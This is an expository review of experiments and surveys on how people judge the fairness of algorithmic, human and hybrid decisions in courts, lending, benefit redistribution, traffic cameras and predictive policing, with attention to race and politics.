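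People may also have noticed what was missing under low involvement. They expected it to be slightly more accurate than the human but rated it slightly less fair. After Hermstrüwer and Langenbach adjusted for accuracy, low involvement had a lower fairness rating than the human, though the difference was only marginally significant.

### Why the two experiments might disagree

The results conflict less than they seem to. In both projects, people rated a human who left most of the work to the algorithm about as highly as a human who worked alone. The results differ for a careful human who used an algorithm. People rated that human higher than the other two in the earlier experiment, but in the court experiments they rated that human no higher than one who left most of the work to the algorithm.

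The wording may explain this, because a brief review still means that a judge looks at every case, while low involvement in the earlier experiment meant that nobody looked at most cases. Someone who wants a person to look at her case might be satisfied with a quick look and still object to a system in which most people get none. The school admissions result fits this explanation, but the refugee result doesn't. People rated low involvement in refugee cases about the same as a human officer, although a refugee presumably wants someone to look at his case as much as a school applicant does.

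People may also have judged accuracy by how many in-depth analyses a case received. Under high involvement, the algorithm and the official each analysed the case in depth, while in the fully human and fully automated arrangements only one of them did. The accuracy ratings follow that number fairly well, which fits the error-correction explanation, since two careful analyses should catch more mistakes than one. But a thorough judge in the hybrid court also adds a second analysis, and people gave her no credit for it, so the number of analyses can't be the whole explanation.

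Another possible explanation is that people assume a judge is careful because of her training and office, so the word "brief" changes their opinion of her less than it would change their opinion of a police officer. The participants also differed, since Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's sample was 63% male and mostly had college degrees. Chen and colleagues had nearly five times as many people, so the court experiments are unlikely to have missed a difference as big as 0.36 points.

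Whatever the explanation, the earlier experiment doesn't remove the worry about human-washing. As Hermstrüwer and Langenbach point out, high human involvement saves no labour, because the human does everything she would have done without the algorithm. Low involvement does save labour, and on average people rated it as fair as the fully human procedure. On the evidence of either project, a government that wanted to cut costs without upsetting people would choose low involvement.

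### Judges who use an AI tool

Both projects compared a human with an algorithm that decides by itself. Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, instead included a judge in every story and varied how much the judge relied on AI. They surveyed 1,800 Americans, 900 about bail and 900 about sentencing, with equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and White people. Depending on the version, the judge relied entirely on their own expertise, consulted an AI tool but also used that expertise, or relied entirely on the tool.

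On a five-point scale of perceived legitimacy, the judge who used only expertise scored 3.32, the one who combined expertise with AI 3.24, and the one who relied on AI 3.14. The scores for procedural fairness were 3.44, 3.35 and 3.21. All of these differences are statistically significant. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, did not find that the hybrid judge scored lower than the judge who worked alone.

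The differences look tiny partly because of how Fine and colleagues measured legitimacy. Most of their items ask about judges in general, for example whether judges are fair and impartial, and a short story about one fictional judge is unlikely to change anyone's mind about that. Participants also chose words to describe the judge in the story from a list that included "honesty" and "biased". The judge gained a point for each positive word and lost one for each negative word. The judge who used only expertise scored 7.20, while the one who combined expertise with AI scored somewhat lower, at 5.59, and the one who relied on AI scored much lower, at 1.41.

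They rated the judge who relied on AI even lower for sentencing (0.81) than for bail (2.08). The robot court experiments may have been too small to detect such a difference.

People did object to a judge who relies entirely on the tool, which is the token review that the human-washing argument describes. Together with the court experiments, this suggests that approval depends heavily on how the review is described. People disapprove when they hear that a judge follows the algorithm, but they don't seem to mind when they hear that a judge briefly reviews its recommendation, even though the two may amount to the same thing in practice. A court could therefore win approval for a token review by describing it as a brief one.

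The wording of the stories may also have unintentionally made the hybrid judge look worse. Saying that a judge "fully relies on their expertise" sounds like a compliment, and a judge who consults a tool may seem to need help by comparison. In the court experiments, some people read a less flattering description of a human judge, who gave the case only a brief review.

Participants could add comments at the end. Some said AI was fine for routine work or as a guide, as long as the judge's own reasoning came first. Others distrusted the data, and one wrote, "Too many incorrectly ruled cases would be used to help AI make decisions." Fine and colleagues sorted the comments with ChatGPT and checked the results against the originals, so the comments are more useful as examples than as a measure of how common each view is.

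### Race and politics

The hybrid court only partly closed the gap for Black liberals. Chen and colleagues describe the gap as closing for White liberals and Black conservatives, so neither race nor politics alone is enough to predict this result.

Earlier summaries of the same research seem to contradict each other. According to a seminar announcement from the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics (ACLE, 2025), the fairness gap in the first experiment was significantly smaller among Black participants than among White participants. Hermstrüwer (2026) reported in the lecture *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* that Black participants found the hybrid court less fair than White participants did.

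An invented example shows how all of this can be true. Suppose White participants rate the human court 5.0, the robot court 4.2 and the hybrid court 5.0, while Black liberals rate them 4.6, 4.2 and 4.4. The gap between the human and robot courts is 0.8 for White participants and 0.4 for Black liberals. The hybrid court closes the whole gap for White participants and half of it for Black liberals, who still rate the hybrid court lower than White participants do.

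If that is roughly what happened, the simplest explanation is that Black liberals think less of human judges to begin with, so their ratings fall less when an algorithm replaces the judge and rise less when a judge supervises it. Fine and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which 84% of Black adults said that the courts and police treat Black people less fairly than White people. But neither the survey nor their own research tests this explanation directly, and their comparison between groups was exploratory.

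Fine and colleagues asked 300 people from each group about bail and another 300 about sentencing. The table shows how fair each group thought the judge's procedure was, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Case and what the judge relied on | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail: expertise | 3.48 | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Bail: expertise and AI | 3.36 | 3.33 | 3.38 |
| Bail: AI | 3.09 | 3.21 | 3.15 |
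| Sentencing: expertise | 3.59 | 3.44 | 3.41 |
| Sentencing: expertise and AI | 3.32 | 3.37 | 3.37 |
| Sentencing: AI | 3.49 | 3.09 | 3.21 |

Fine and colleagues conclude that Black participants trusted AI-assisted decisions more than the other groups did and thought them fairer. The table doesn't really support this. When the judge combined expertise with AI, Black participants gave slightly lower ratings than White participants for both bail and sentencing. Their average ratings across all the stories were higher, but that average includes stories in which the judge used no AI, so it can't show that they are more open to AI. For perceived legitimacy, the effect of AI didn't differ significantly between the groups.

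The exception is the judge who relied on AI for sentencing, whom Black participants rated at 3.49 and White participants at 3.21. Black participants rated the judge who relied on AI for bail lower than any other group did. There is no obvious reason why Black participants would welcome AI for prison sentences but reject it for bail, and each figure comes from only about 100 people.

When a judge consulted AI instead of deciding alone, White participants' ratings of procedural fairness did not change for bail and fell by 0.04 for sentencing, while Black participants' ratings fell by 0.12 and 0.27. This matches Chen and colleagues' finding that a judge with an algorithm is as good as a judge alone for White people but not for many Black people. The match is suggestive, but the racial difference in AI's effect on procedural fairness, averaged over bail and sentencing, was not statistically significant.

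In Fine and colleagues' sample, Black participants rated the judge who used only expertise higher than White participants did, which is some evidence against the idea that Black participants distrust judges. They may instead have objected to the algorithm itself, perhaps because they expect it to repeat past discrimination.

In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study, by contrast, Black participants rated the procedures as more accurate than other participants did (5.65 against 4.75), and also as fairer. This held even for the algorithm deciding alone, whose accuracy they rated at 5.34 against 4.68 from others. Republicans rated the procedures as fairer than Democrats did, and people who identified with neither party gave the lowest ratings. These are differences in overall ratings, so they don't show which group a human reviewer reassures most. It would be rash to conclude from this that Black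 Americans as a group either favour or oppose AI in court.

Fine and colleagues also asked participants how much they trusted AI in the justice system and how much they thought judges trusted it. White participants' own trust was 0.38 points higher for every extra point of trust they attributed to judges, and Black participants' was 0.65 points higher. Fine and colleagues interpret this as suggesting that judges' endorsement can increase people's trust, especially Black people's. If so, a judge's visible confidence in a tool would be another means of human-washing. But people often assume that others think as they do, so participants who trusted AI may have guessed that judges trusted it too.

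A court that surveyed the public before adopting a hybrid system could easily misread the answers. The average rating would show no gap, because the judge fully reassures more people than she partly reassures. But Black Americans are more likely than White Americans to face arrest and prison, so the people with the most doubts about the hybrid court would include many of those most likely to appear before it.

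## Choosing a decision-maker when results are known

In the court experiments, some people may have rated the algorithm as less fair than the judge because they guessed that it made more mistakes. Researchers can test this by showing people each decision-maker's record before they choose. If doubts about accuracy explain the whole gap, people who see equally good records should have no preference between a human and an algorithm. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, tested this with 9,030 American adults and found that a small preference for humans remained.

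### Judges and bank managers against algorithms

Each person read about one of two decisions. In one, a judge or an algorithm decides which defendants stay in jail until trial. In the other, a bank manager or an algorithm decides who gets a loan. People then saw ten pairs of decision-makers, chose one from each pair and rated each decision-maker's performance from 1 to 7. Some pairs had two humans, some had two algorithms, and some had one of each.

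Bansak and Paulson described each decision-maker to participants with three percentages. One was the share of defendants who commit a crime after a mistaken release, or the share of borrowers who don't repay. The other two were *false positive rates*, the share of low-risk people whom the decision-maker wrongly jails or denies a loan, one for White people and one for minorities. Bansak and Paulson drew the numbers at random, so on average the humans' records were as good as the algorithms'. They measured unfairness by the difference between the two false positive rates, and told participants that unequal rates raise concerns about racial discrimination.

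The table shows how many percentage points a decision-maker's chance of being chosen fell for each one-point rise in a measure. The loan figures are larger mainly because the loan percentages ranged only from 0 to 10, while the defendant percentages ranged from 10 to 50.

| Measure | Pretrial release | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes after release, or unpaid loans | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| False positives among minorities | 0.8 | 3.6 |
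| False positives among White people | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Difference between the two false positive rates | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Bansak and Paulson conclude that people cared most about crime and unpaid loans and least about unfairness. But whether crime came first depends on how the errors are counted. A judge who wrongly jails one more in every hundred low-risk defendants, among both White and minority defendants, loses 1.4 points (0.6 plus 0.8), more than the 1.1 points lost for a one-point rise in crime. Bansak and Paulson also acknowledge that the label "crime rate" may have made that figure seem more important.

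The low weight on unfairness is clearer, but it doesn't necessarily mean people are indifferent to race. Suppose algorithm A wrongly jails 30% of low-risk White defendants and 40% of low-risk minority defendants, while B wrongly jails 40% of both. With the weights in the table, A gains 6 points for its lower White rate and loses 2 for the difference, so most people would choose A. That seems reasonable, since B is more equal but no better for minority defendants. People also put more weight on wrongly jailing minority defendants than White ones, especially if they were Democrats or not White. Republicans weighted the two about equally.

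### The remaining preference for humans

When a judge competed with an algorithm, people chose the judge about 54% of the time, a lead of 7.6 points. A bank manager's lead over an algorithm was 4.3 points. People also rated the humans as performing better, although the algorithms' records were equally good on average. Bansak and Paulson estimate that an algorithm would overcome the judge's lead if its decisions led to a crime rate 8 points lower. Treating the races more equally would not be enough, even if the gap between them fell from 40 points, the largest possible, to zero.

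Republicans favoured the judge by 12.7 points and Democrats by 4.5. People's choices differed even more according to their beliefs about real judges and algorithms. After the choices, Bansak and Paulson asked which of the two is really better at keeping crime low and at treating racial groups equally. The third of people who named algorithms for both had chosen the algorithm 56% of the time. The roughly 40% who named judges for both had chosen the judge 63% of the time.

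So part of the preference for humans may still come from a belief about accuracy. Someone who thinks algorithms are unreliable may not fully trust a table of figures that shows otherwise. But as in the robot court experiments, the question about accuracy came afterwards, so people may have fitted their answers to their choices.

### Fairness in words and in choices

Bansak and Paulson also asked people directly which goal mattered most. For pretrial release, 54% named a low crime rate, 26% named equal false positive rates across racial groups and 20% named low false positive rates. People ranked equality above avoiding wrongful detention, but gave equality much less weight in their choices.

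Respondents may have thought they were supposed to say fairness matters, or they may support it in principle but not when it means giving up something else. They may also have overlooked unfairness because the tables showed the two rates but not the difference between them. If that were the main reason, people who took longer over the survey or had a college degree should have given unfairness more weight, and they didn't.

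People's stated views on fairness may still matter in politics. In a 2020 referendum, Californians rejected a plan to replace cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments, after a roughly $10 million campaign described the assessments as discriminatory. Those voters heard arguments about bias but were not given a table and asked to weigh bias against crime.

### The same mistakes by an analyst and a model

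In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023), 179 American crowdworkers saw assessments of how likely ten loan applicants were to repay, one at a time. Half the participants read that a credit analyst had made the assessments and half that a statistical model had, but the assessments were identical. After each one, participants learned whether the applicant had repaid. Four of the ten assessments were wrong, and each of these had wrongly marked as a bad risk someone who repaid.

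Participants rated the analyst and the model about the same until the first mistake. After it, they rated both lower, and the model's ratings then fell below the analyst's. By the end, the model scored a third of a standard deviation lower on fairness, about the same gap as in the robot court experiments, and half a standard deviation lower on whether participants' own bank should use it. Participants also thought the model was less accurate, though it had got exactly the same cases right and wrong as the analyst. Knowing the results therefore doesn't guarantee that people will judge a person and a model with the same record equally.

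Mok and colleagues also varied who suffered from the mistakes. In the unbiased version, two men and two women were wrongly rated bad risks. In the biased version all four were women, so the assessor had rated every woman who repaid her loan a bad risk. After the first mistake, the gap between analyst and model was statistically significant only in the biased version. Mok and colleagues conclude that people punish an algorithm more harshly than a human for a biased mistake.

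The evidence for this is weak. After one mistake, participants had seen only one woman get a bad assessment, which is hardly enough to reveal a pattern. Part of the difference also arose because people rated the analyst slightly higher in the biased version than in the unbiased one. It's hard to see why bias would make the analyst more acceptable, and with about 45 people in each version, this could easily be chance. In Bansak and Paulson's much larger experiment, people penalized unfairness about equally in humans and algorithms.

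Participants left few comments, but two people who had seen the analyst mark down every creditworthy woman described the analyst as fair.

### Students who chose the algorithm

In both of these experiments, people judged decisions about others. In the experiment that Neuroscience News reported, people instead chose who would redistribute their own earnings (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024, *Ruled by robots*).

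Nearly all the participants were students, recruited through the University of Hamburg. They earned tokens from a coin toss, a timed task of counting zeros and a puzzle from an intelligence test, which represented luck, effort and talent respectively. Each participant then saw what they and a partner had earned, and chose a human or an algorithm to divide it. If the partners disagreed, one partner's choice was picked at random.

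The human decision-maker was another participant, whom the researchers paid a flat fee and asked to "make a fair decision". The algorithm based its decisions on a separate survey of 506 people in Britain and Germany about fair ways to divide the tokens. For example, when one partner had earned 100 tokens by counting zeros and the other none, 76% of those surveyed left the tokens where they were and 22% split them equally. The algorithm therefore had a 76% chance of leaving them and a 22% chance of splitting them equally.

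Participants picked the algorithm in about 64% of their choices. Chugunova and Luhan had expected people to choose it mainly to avoid a biased human. To test this, the researchers asked everyone at the start which of two paintings they preferred, and in some sessions revealed the answers so that a human decision-maker could favour people with the same taste. Participants chose the algorithm just as often whether such favouritism would have helped them, hurt them or made no difference.

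The choice may have favoured the algorithm, which combined the judgements of several hundred people, while the human was an anonymous, untrained student. A judge or a bank manager is a stronger alternative, which may be why Bansak and Paulson's participants tended to prefer the human.

After six rounds with different partners, participants saw the decisions and rated how fair and how satisfying each was, from 1 to 7. Human decisions scored about a quarter of a point higher on both, after adjusting for the final distribution of tokens. The difference in fairness is less certain than the difference in satisfaction. In an analysis that also included people given no choice of decision-maker, the fairness difference was only 0.12 and could be due to chance. An earlier working paper on the experiment, *Ruled by robots* (2022), concluded that people thought both kinds of decision equally fair.

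The algorithm was also flawed because it decided separately about luck, effort and talent. It might split the tokens that one partner had worked for but let the other keep the winnings from a coin toss, a combination that no common principle of fairness supports. Such inconsistencies affected 13% of the algorithm's decisions and 3% of the humans'. Participants rated inconsistent decisions about 1.4 points less fair, whether the algorithm or a human made them.

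### Why choices and ratings can disagree

Chugunova and Luhan's participants chose a decision-maker from a description but gave ratings after seeing results. People can reasonably like how a method sounds and then be disappointed by what it produces. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the human's small advantage in the ratings remained after adjusting for how the tokens were divided and for inconsistency.

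Choosing a decision-maker also makes participants compare a human with an algorithm and consider the faults of both, while rating a decision only requires them to look at that decision. *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*, from the University of Exeter, shows the effect of comparison in an experiment where more than 11,000 people in eight European countries estimated their risk of discrimination when applying for a public-sector job. People who had first thought about AI expected more discrimination from human recruiters, and people who had first thought about human recruiters expected less from AI.

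Choices also don't measure how strongly people feel. Suppose that 63 people out of 100 rate the algorithm 5.0 and the human 4.9, while the other 37 rate the algorithm 3.9 and the human 4.8. The algorithm would win 63% of the choices, but its average rating would be about a quarter of a point lower. A survey of choices could mislead a government in this way, but this probably doesn't explain the Hamburg result. If participants had split like this, they should have been happier when they got the decision-maker they had picked, and they weren't.

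People may also give a human credit for trying to be fair. Chugunova and Luhan suggest that people rate algorithms lower because algorithms have no intentions. This fits Locci and Massoni's finding that people thought a mild penalty fairer when it came from a person who could have chosen a harsh one.

For a welfare office, people's choices between decision-makers are a better guide than their ratings to whether voters would support an AI system. Ratings are more useful for predicting how claimants will feel when they receive a decision. Neither measures whether claimants would accept the decision as binding.

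### Records that people rarely see

Outside experiments, people rarely get to compare two decision-makers' records, and for pretrial release part of the record doesn't exist. No one can observe whether a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble if released, so researchers can only estimate how many detentions were mistakes. Similarly, a bank can't observe whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. Mok and colleagues could show participants the right answers because they used data on people who had already borrowed.

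People sound much more hostile to algorithms when they aren't given figures on how decision-makers perform. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey in which fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final call without human supervision on matters such as loans and parole. In Bansak and Paulson's study, which provided such figures, respondents chose algorithms that decided alone over judges and bank managers nearly half the time. The missing figures are one possible reason for the difference. Another is that people in the survey could ask for human supervision, whereas Bansak and Paulson offered no hybrid decision.

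People want both accuracy and a human involved when they can have them. Wadley's *The algorithm will see you now?* describes a conjoint experiment from December 2024 in which 3,000 American adults chose between medical visits that used AI. An AI that performed at least as well as a specialist raised a visit's chance of being chosen by up to 32.5%, and the presence of a clinician raised it by 18.4%.

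Bansak and Paulson's tables also left out procedure, so people could not choose a decision-maker that explained its decisions or allowed appeals, as Wang and colleagues' job seekers could. The tables left out speed too, so people could not accept less accuracy in return for a faster decision, which matters to those waiting for a benefit.

The biggest limitation is that the people choosing were observers. They were more likely to become victims of crime than to be jailed, which may be why they gave crime so much weight. A defendant awaiting a release decision would probably care far more about the false positive rate.

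## Police officers, traffic cameras and policing algorithms

Police officers mostly choose whom to deal with, whereas judges and bank managers decide about people who are already waiting for an answer. Americans deal with the police most often at traffic stops. An officer who sees a car run a red light can let it go, write a ticket or ask what is in the boot. Many cities have installed cameras at junctions to catch these drivers instead.

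A red-light camera applies a fixed rule to something that has already happened, and the driver can look at the photograph and dispute whether the car crossed the line on red. Predictive policing software estimates where crime is likely to occur, or who is likely to commit it, and police use the estimate to decide where to send officers. Someone whom officers stop on a "high-risk" street may have done nothing, and has no comparable way to dispute the forecast.

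Illinois requires people to review every event that a traffic camera records, so a Chicago camera ticket is close to a hybrid of human and automated decision-making. In 2019, reviewers in Chicago confirmed only 31% of red-light events and 28% of speeding events as violations (Sutton and Tilahun, 2022, *Red-Light and Speed Cameras*).

### Cameras and the race of the officers

The theory of *representative bureaucracy* holds that people trust a public service more when its officials share their background. Under *passive representation*, sharing that background is enough, even if the officials don't act differently because of it. A camera has no background, so using cameras instead of officers might reduce trust in a city among people who share a background with its police, and reduce it less among people who don't.

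Miller and Keiser (2021), in *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*, tested whether the race of police officers affects whether people prefer a traffic camera to the police. In December 2019, 116 Black and 278 White Americans read a mock news story about a junction where drivers kept running the red light. The city could either station police there or install a camera. *Humans or Machines*, an earlier plan for the experiment, specified that an officer would be there 24 hours a day and that the two options would cost the same. The story was identical for all participants except for its photograph, which showed either two Black officers or two White officers. Participants rated the police and the camera on five-point scales, and Miller and Keiser recorded who rated the camera higher than the police.

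Black respondents favoured the camera more when the officers pictured were White. According to Université Laval's *Bureaucratie représentative et attitudes envers la prise de décision automatisée*, a French summary of the study, 43% preferred the camera when the photograph showed Black officers and 59% when it showed White ones. On a second measure, described in the summary as covering both fairness and preference, the figures were 45% and 69%. White respondents' answers didn't differ significantly with the photograph.

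If half the Black respondents saw each photograph, there were only 58 in each group, and a difference between two groups of that size has a margin of error of about 18 points. The 16-point difference is within that margin, so it is less secure than the 24-point difference, which is outside it. The original plan included a third group that saw no photograph, but the published experiment didn't, so we can't tell whether seeing White officers made Black respondents more likely to prefer the camera or seeing Black officers made them less likely to.

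Miller and Keiser chose cameras because they take race out of the decision and remove the meeting with an officer. The meeting seems to matter: 36% of the Black respondents who saw White officers put the likelihood of a search among the top two factors in judging the fairness of police encounters, against 16% of those who saw Black officers. A camera can't listen to a driver's excuse, which is a defect if people want to be heard, but it also can't search the car. Someone who expects an officer to treat him as a suspect may be relieved to deal with a machine, even though, on the standing explanation, a machine can't show him that he belongs.

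Minorities don't always prefer automation when officials are from another group. A later conjoint experiment, *Bureaucrat or artificial intelligence* (2024), found no clear preference between the two.

### Do people drive differently?

Ratings of a news story don't show whether people would obey the law more. *Does Black and Blue Matter* (Alston and Owens, 2023) reports an online experiment in which 663 Black and 832 White Americans could earn money by driving fast. The experiment involved police officers but no cameras, so it is relevant to the question of who enforces the rule, but only indirectly to automation.

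Participants imagined driving five miles to a grocery store through City A, a real but unnamed city, on a road with a 45 mph limit. They could choose any speed up to 100 mph. Drivers who avoided a ticket earned three points for each mph, and those who got one lost 60 points. A hundred points were worth a dollar. Participants knew that the odds of a ticket depended on the driver's speed and characteristics and on real ticketing data from the city, but they didn't know the exact odds. Alston and Owens also told them the racial make-up of the city and its police force, which produced four combinations. The table shows the average speeds.

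| Police force | City | Black participants (mph) | White participants (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority White | Majority White | 46.6 | 48.0 |
| Mostly non-White | Majority White | 45.6 | 49.8 |
| Majority White | Mostly non-White | 46.6 | 50.8 |
| Mostly non-White | Mostly non-White | 46.8 | 48.9 |

Black participants drove at about the same speed everywhere, while White participants drove up to 2.7 mph faster where the police didn't match the residents. This reverses Miller and Keiser's result, in which the officers' race affected Black respondents but not White ones. One reason may be that Black participants were already within 2 mph of the limit on average, which left them little room to slow down.

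Black participants thought a ticket more likely than White participants did at speeds up to 60 mph, but this doesn't fully explain their caution. Alston and Owens calculated the best speed for each participant, given their beliefs about tickets and appetite for risk. It averaged 61 mph. Black participants chose speeds 17% to 20% below their own best speed, and White participants 9% to 15% below. Alston and Owens suggest that this gap reflects the unpleasantness of being stopped, which Black participants may have expected to be worse. But the calculation depends on an assumed formula for how people value money, and very few participants mentioned fear of the police when asked what they had been thinking about. If the suggestion is right, a city that switched to cameras would spare Black drivers this unpleasantness.

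Participants later decided whether to drive through City A again or try a new city, City B. Before deciding, they could bid up to 24 points for each of twelve facts about City B. The computer picked one fact and a random price, and revealed the fact to anyone who had bid at least that much. Black participants bid an average of 7.64 points to learn the racial make-up of City B's police, compared with 4.55 for White participants. That is about 68% more, although Alston and Owens give the difference as 167% in their text.

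Black participants thus cared more about who would be policing them, though it had made no difference to their speed in City A. In a follow-up survey, Black respondents also expected non-White officers to speak more respectfully to a Black driver than White officers would. As in the Californian research, people's feelings about the police seem to be a poor predictor of whether they comply.

### Cameras as a remedy for racial profiling

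Supporters of speed cameras usually argue that the cameras save lives. Ralph, Barajas and colleagues (2022), in *Can a racial justice frame help overcome opposition to automated traffic enforcement*, tested a racial justice argument. According to Rutgers' *Support for Traffic Cameras Increases*, they surveyed 1,468 American adults. Some read about a camera programme designed to reduce racial bias and contact with the police, and others read a shorter description of how the cameras would work. Support was 71% in the first group and 57% in the second.

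Ralph and colleagues report this as an *odds ratio* of 1.88. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds of supporting cameras were 71/29, or about 2.45, with the message and 57/43, or about 1.33, without it. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.85, close to the reported figure. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the message made no difference. The share of supporters rose by about a quarter, from 57% to 71%, so a ratio of 1.88 doesn't mean that 88% more people supported cameras.

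The 95% interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 1.11 to 3.18. If support is 57% without the message, this means support of about 60% to 81% with it. The message probably helped, but the effect could be small or large. The interval is surprisingly wide. If all 1,468 people had taken part in the experiment, half in each group, it would have run from roughly 1.5 to 2.3, so either the experiment used only some of them or the survey weights made the estimate less precise.

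The message worked about as well on White people as on Black people. Planetizen's *Don't Wokewash the Status Quo*, an opinion piece in favour of cameras, quotes support rising from 68% to 86% among Black respondents, 64% to 88% among Hispanic respondents and 49% to 66% among White respondents. Dislike of profiling could explain the White increase. Self-interest can't explain much of it, since White drivers have less to fear from profiling. In Verasight's *More than three-quarters oppose police using race to decide who to stop* (2026), 78% of 1,000 Americans rejected the practice. White respondents in Miller and Keiser's experiment saw only a photograph of some officers, and may not have thought about bias until someone raised it.

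Ralph and colleagues had worried that the message might put off White people, conservatives or those who approve of profiling. They found no backlash, though the message had no effect on some groups. They can't say which part of it worked, because it offered both less bias and less contact with the police, and was longer than the other description. They also measured only support for a policy, and drivers who like the idea of cameras may feel differently after getting a $100 ticket.

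### Who gets the tickets

Chicago has used red-light cameras since 2003 and speed cameras since 2013. Milevski (2022), in *Chicago's "Race-Neutral" Traffic Cameras Ticket Black and Latino Drivers the Most*, reported that households in majority Black and Hispanic ZIP codes received tickets at about twice the rate of those in White areas between 2015 and 2019. Streetsblog NYC's *Support for Camera Enforcement Increases When Put in Racial Justice Context* (2022) reported that majority Black ZIP codes had 27% of the population and received 38% of the speed camera tickets, although they did not have a disproportionate share of the cameras.

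Sutton and Tilahun analysed 2.7 million tickets for the city and found a similar pattern. After they accounted for traffic and road type, cameras in majority Black areas ticketed no larger a share of passing vehicles than cameras in majority White areas. The disparity appeared when they looked at where the ticketed vehicles' owners lived.

Part of the gap in tickets between majority Black and majority White areas comes from which roads have cameras. Red-light cameras within 350 feet of a freeway issued 170% more tickets than others, all else equal. They made up 13% of red-light cameras and issued 32% of the tickets. In majority Black areas, 21% of the red-light cameras were that close to a freeway, compared with 10% in majority White areas. Part of the gap probably comes from how much people have to drive. Areas with fewer chain grocery stores nearby received more tickets, perhaps because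 residents travel further to shop. After adjusting for such factors, Sutton and Tilahun still found more tickets per household in majority Black areas. They had no data on how far or where each vehicle went, so differences in driving may account for the rest.

The usual alternative to a traffic camera is an officer, and in Chicago police stops fell more disproportionately on Black drivers than camera tickets did. Xu, Smart and colleagues (2024), in *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops*, used phone location data to estimate who was driving on each road. Where half the drivers were Black, Black drivers accounted for about 70% of police stops, according to University of Illinois Chicago's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras*, while cameras ticketed Black drivers only slightly more than their share of drivers would predict.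 The comparison is rough because the researchers had to infer the race of ticketed drivers from the neighbourhood to which the city had mailed the ticket.

This is compatible with the doubled ticket rate because Xu and colleagues compared ticketed drivers with the drivers on that road, whereas ProPublica compared households across the city. Even if a camera treats everyone who passes it almost alike, residents of one neighbourhood can get more tickets because they pass cameras far more often.

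Whether people should accept a racial disparity in automated penalties depends partly on what they compare it with. In an invented example, officers penalise 300 Black and 100 White drivers a month, while cameras would penalise 200 Black and 50 White drivers. The cameras would raise the ratio of Black to White drivers penalised from three to four, but they would penalise 100 fewer Black drivers a month. In *Net versus relative impacts in public policy automation*, 973 Black Americans faced trade-offs of this kind in two conjoint experiments, one about traffic cameras and one about pretrial detention. They were willing to tolerate some disparity in return for a net improvement for their community.

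That makes it harder to argue that Black Americans will find any automated system with unequal burdens unacceptable. But if a city adds cameras and its officers stop as many Black drivers as before, Black residents get extra tickets and nothing in return.

Gipson Rankin and Moses (2024) argue in *Automated Stategraft* that traffic cameras drain wealth from Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods under the guise of law enforcement. Chicago households paid roughly $51 million a year in camera fines and late fees between 2016 and 2019. A red-light ticket cost $100 whatever the driver earned, and late fees were added for anyone who couldn't pay on time. This is mainly an objection to the city's normative legitimacy. A defender of cameras can answer that they generally make roads safer, including for people in the neighbourhoods that get the most tickets. That justifies having cameras, but not charging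 everyone the same fine regardless of income.

Ralph recommends placing cameras based on crash statistics alone. This might do little in Chicago, where the number of cameras in Black neighbourhoods wasn't the main problem. Ralph also recommends spending the revenue on safer roads instead of police or city budgets, which would address part of Gipson Rankin and Moses's complaint. Sutton and Tilahun propose scaling fines to income, which would reduce the burden more directly.

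None of the experiments on cameras followed people who had received tickets, and the records from Chicago are hard to interpret. Owners paid 98% of their tickets in some areas and 32% in others. Owners who don't pay might be protesting, but in poor areas they more likely don't have $100. Political acceptance has been fragile. The number of American municipalities with red-light cameras fell from 533 in 2012 to 345 by 2020, and places that recently gave up cameras most often cited public opposition to how little the authorities disclosed about them.

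### Software that predicts

The main defence of traffic cameras, that they apply one rule to everybody, is not available for predictive policing. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's policing scenario, people rated a forecasting algorithm about as fair as an officer. Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, asked whether it matters who uses the software and on whom.

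A survey of 4,198 Americans in late 2021 and early 2022 presented stories in which the local sheriff's office or the FBI was considering an AI tool. The tool either predicted where crime would occur or reviewed officers' cases for misconduct. In every story, critics warned that such tools may make errors and invade privacy. In half the stories, the agency also admitted that it lacked the resources and expertise to use the tool fully.

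People trusted the sheriff to use the tool responsibly more than they trusted the FBI, by 0.27 on a five-point scale. They were also slightly more willing to pay taxes for the sheriff's tool and to share their own data with it. Average support for the tool was still slightly below the neutral midpoint in both cases, at 2.84 for the sheriff's and 2.76 for the FBI's.

Schiff and colleagues attribute the difference to local officials being close to the community and knowing it. Politics could also explain some of it, since most American sheriffs are Republicans. Republicans trusted the sheriff much more than the FBI, while strong Democrats trusted the sheriff slightly less.

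On average, people rated software that watches the police and software that directs them alike, though Schiff and colleagues had expected them to prefer the first. Republicans leaned towards predictive policing and Democrats towards misconduct reviews. Surprisingly, strong Democrats supported even predictive policing more than strong Republicans did (2.99 against 2.70), although Democrats felt much colder towards the police. This may be because they trust software more than officers, as Miller and Keiser's Black respondents seem to have done when the officers were White.

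Black respondents supported predictive policing, relative to misconduct reviews, less than other respondents did, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). Race made no significant difference to which tool people preferred on trust, taxes or data sharing. With four questions, one such result could easily be chance. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that Black Americans are especially opposed to predictive policing, and none to the idea that they welcome it as some welcome cameras. It also didn't test patrols planned by officers without software, so it can't show whether people consider human or AI planning fairer.

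People were as willing to trust an agency that admitted it lacked the expertise to use its tool properly as one that made no such admission. Similarly, in the court experiments, how carefully a judge checked the algorithm did not change people's views.

### Facial recognition and number plates

Facial recognition falls between a traffic camera and a forecast. The software compares a face with those on a list, so each match is either right or wrong, but police decide whose faces go on the list and where to look for them. Tests by the US standards agency NIST, cited by the University of Reading, show that the leading systems still wrongly match non-White faces slightly more often than White ones, though at rates below 0.5%. If an error rate of 0.5% applied to each person scanned, police would get 50 false matches from a crowd of 10,000.

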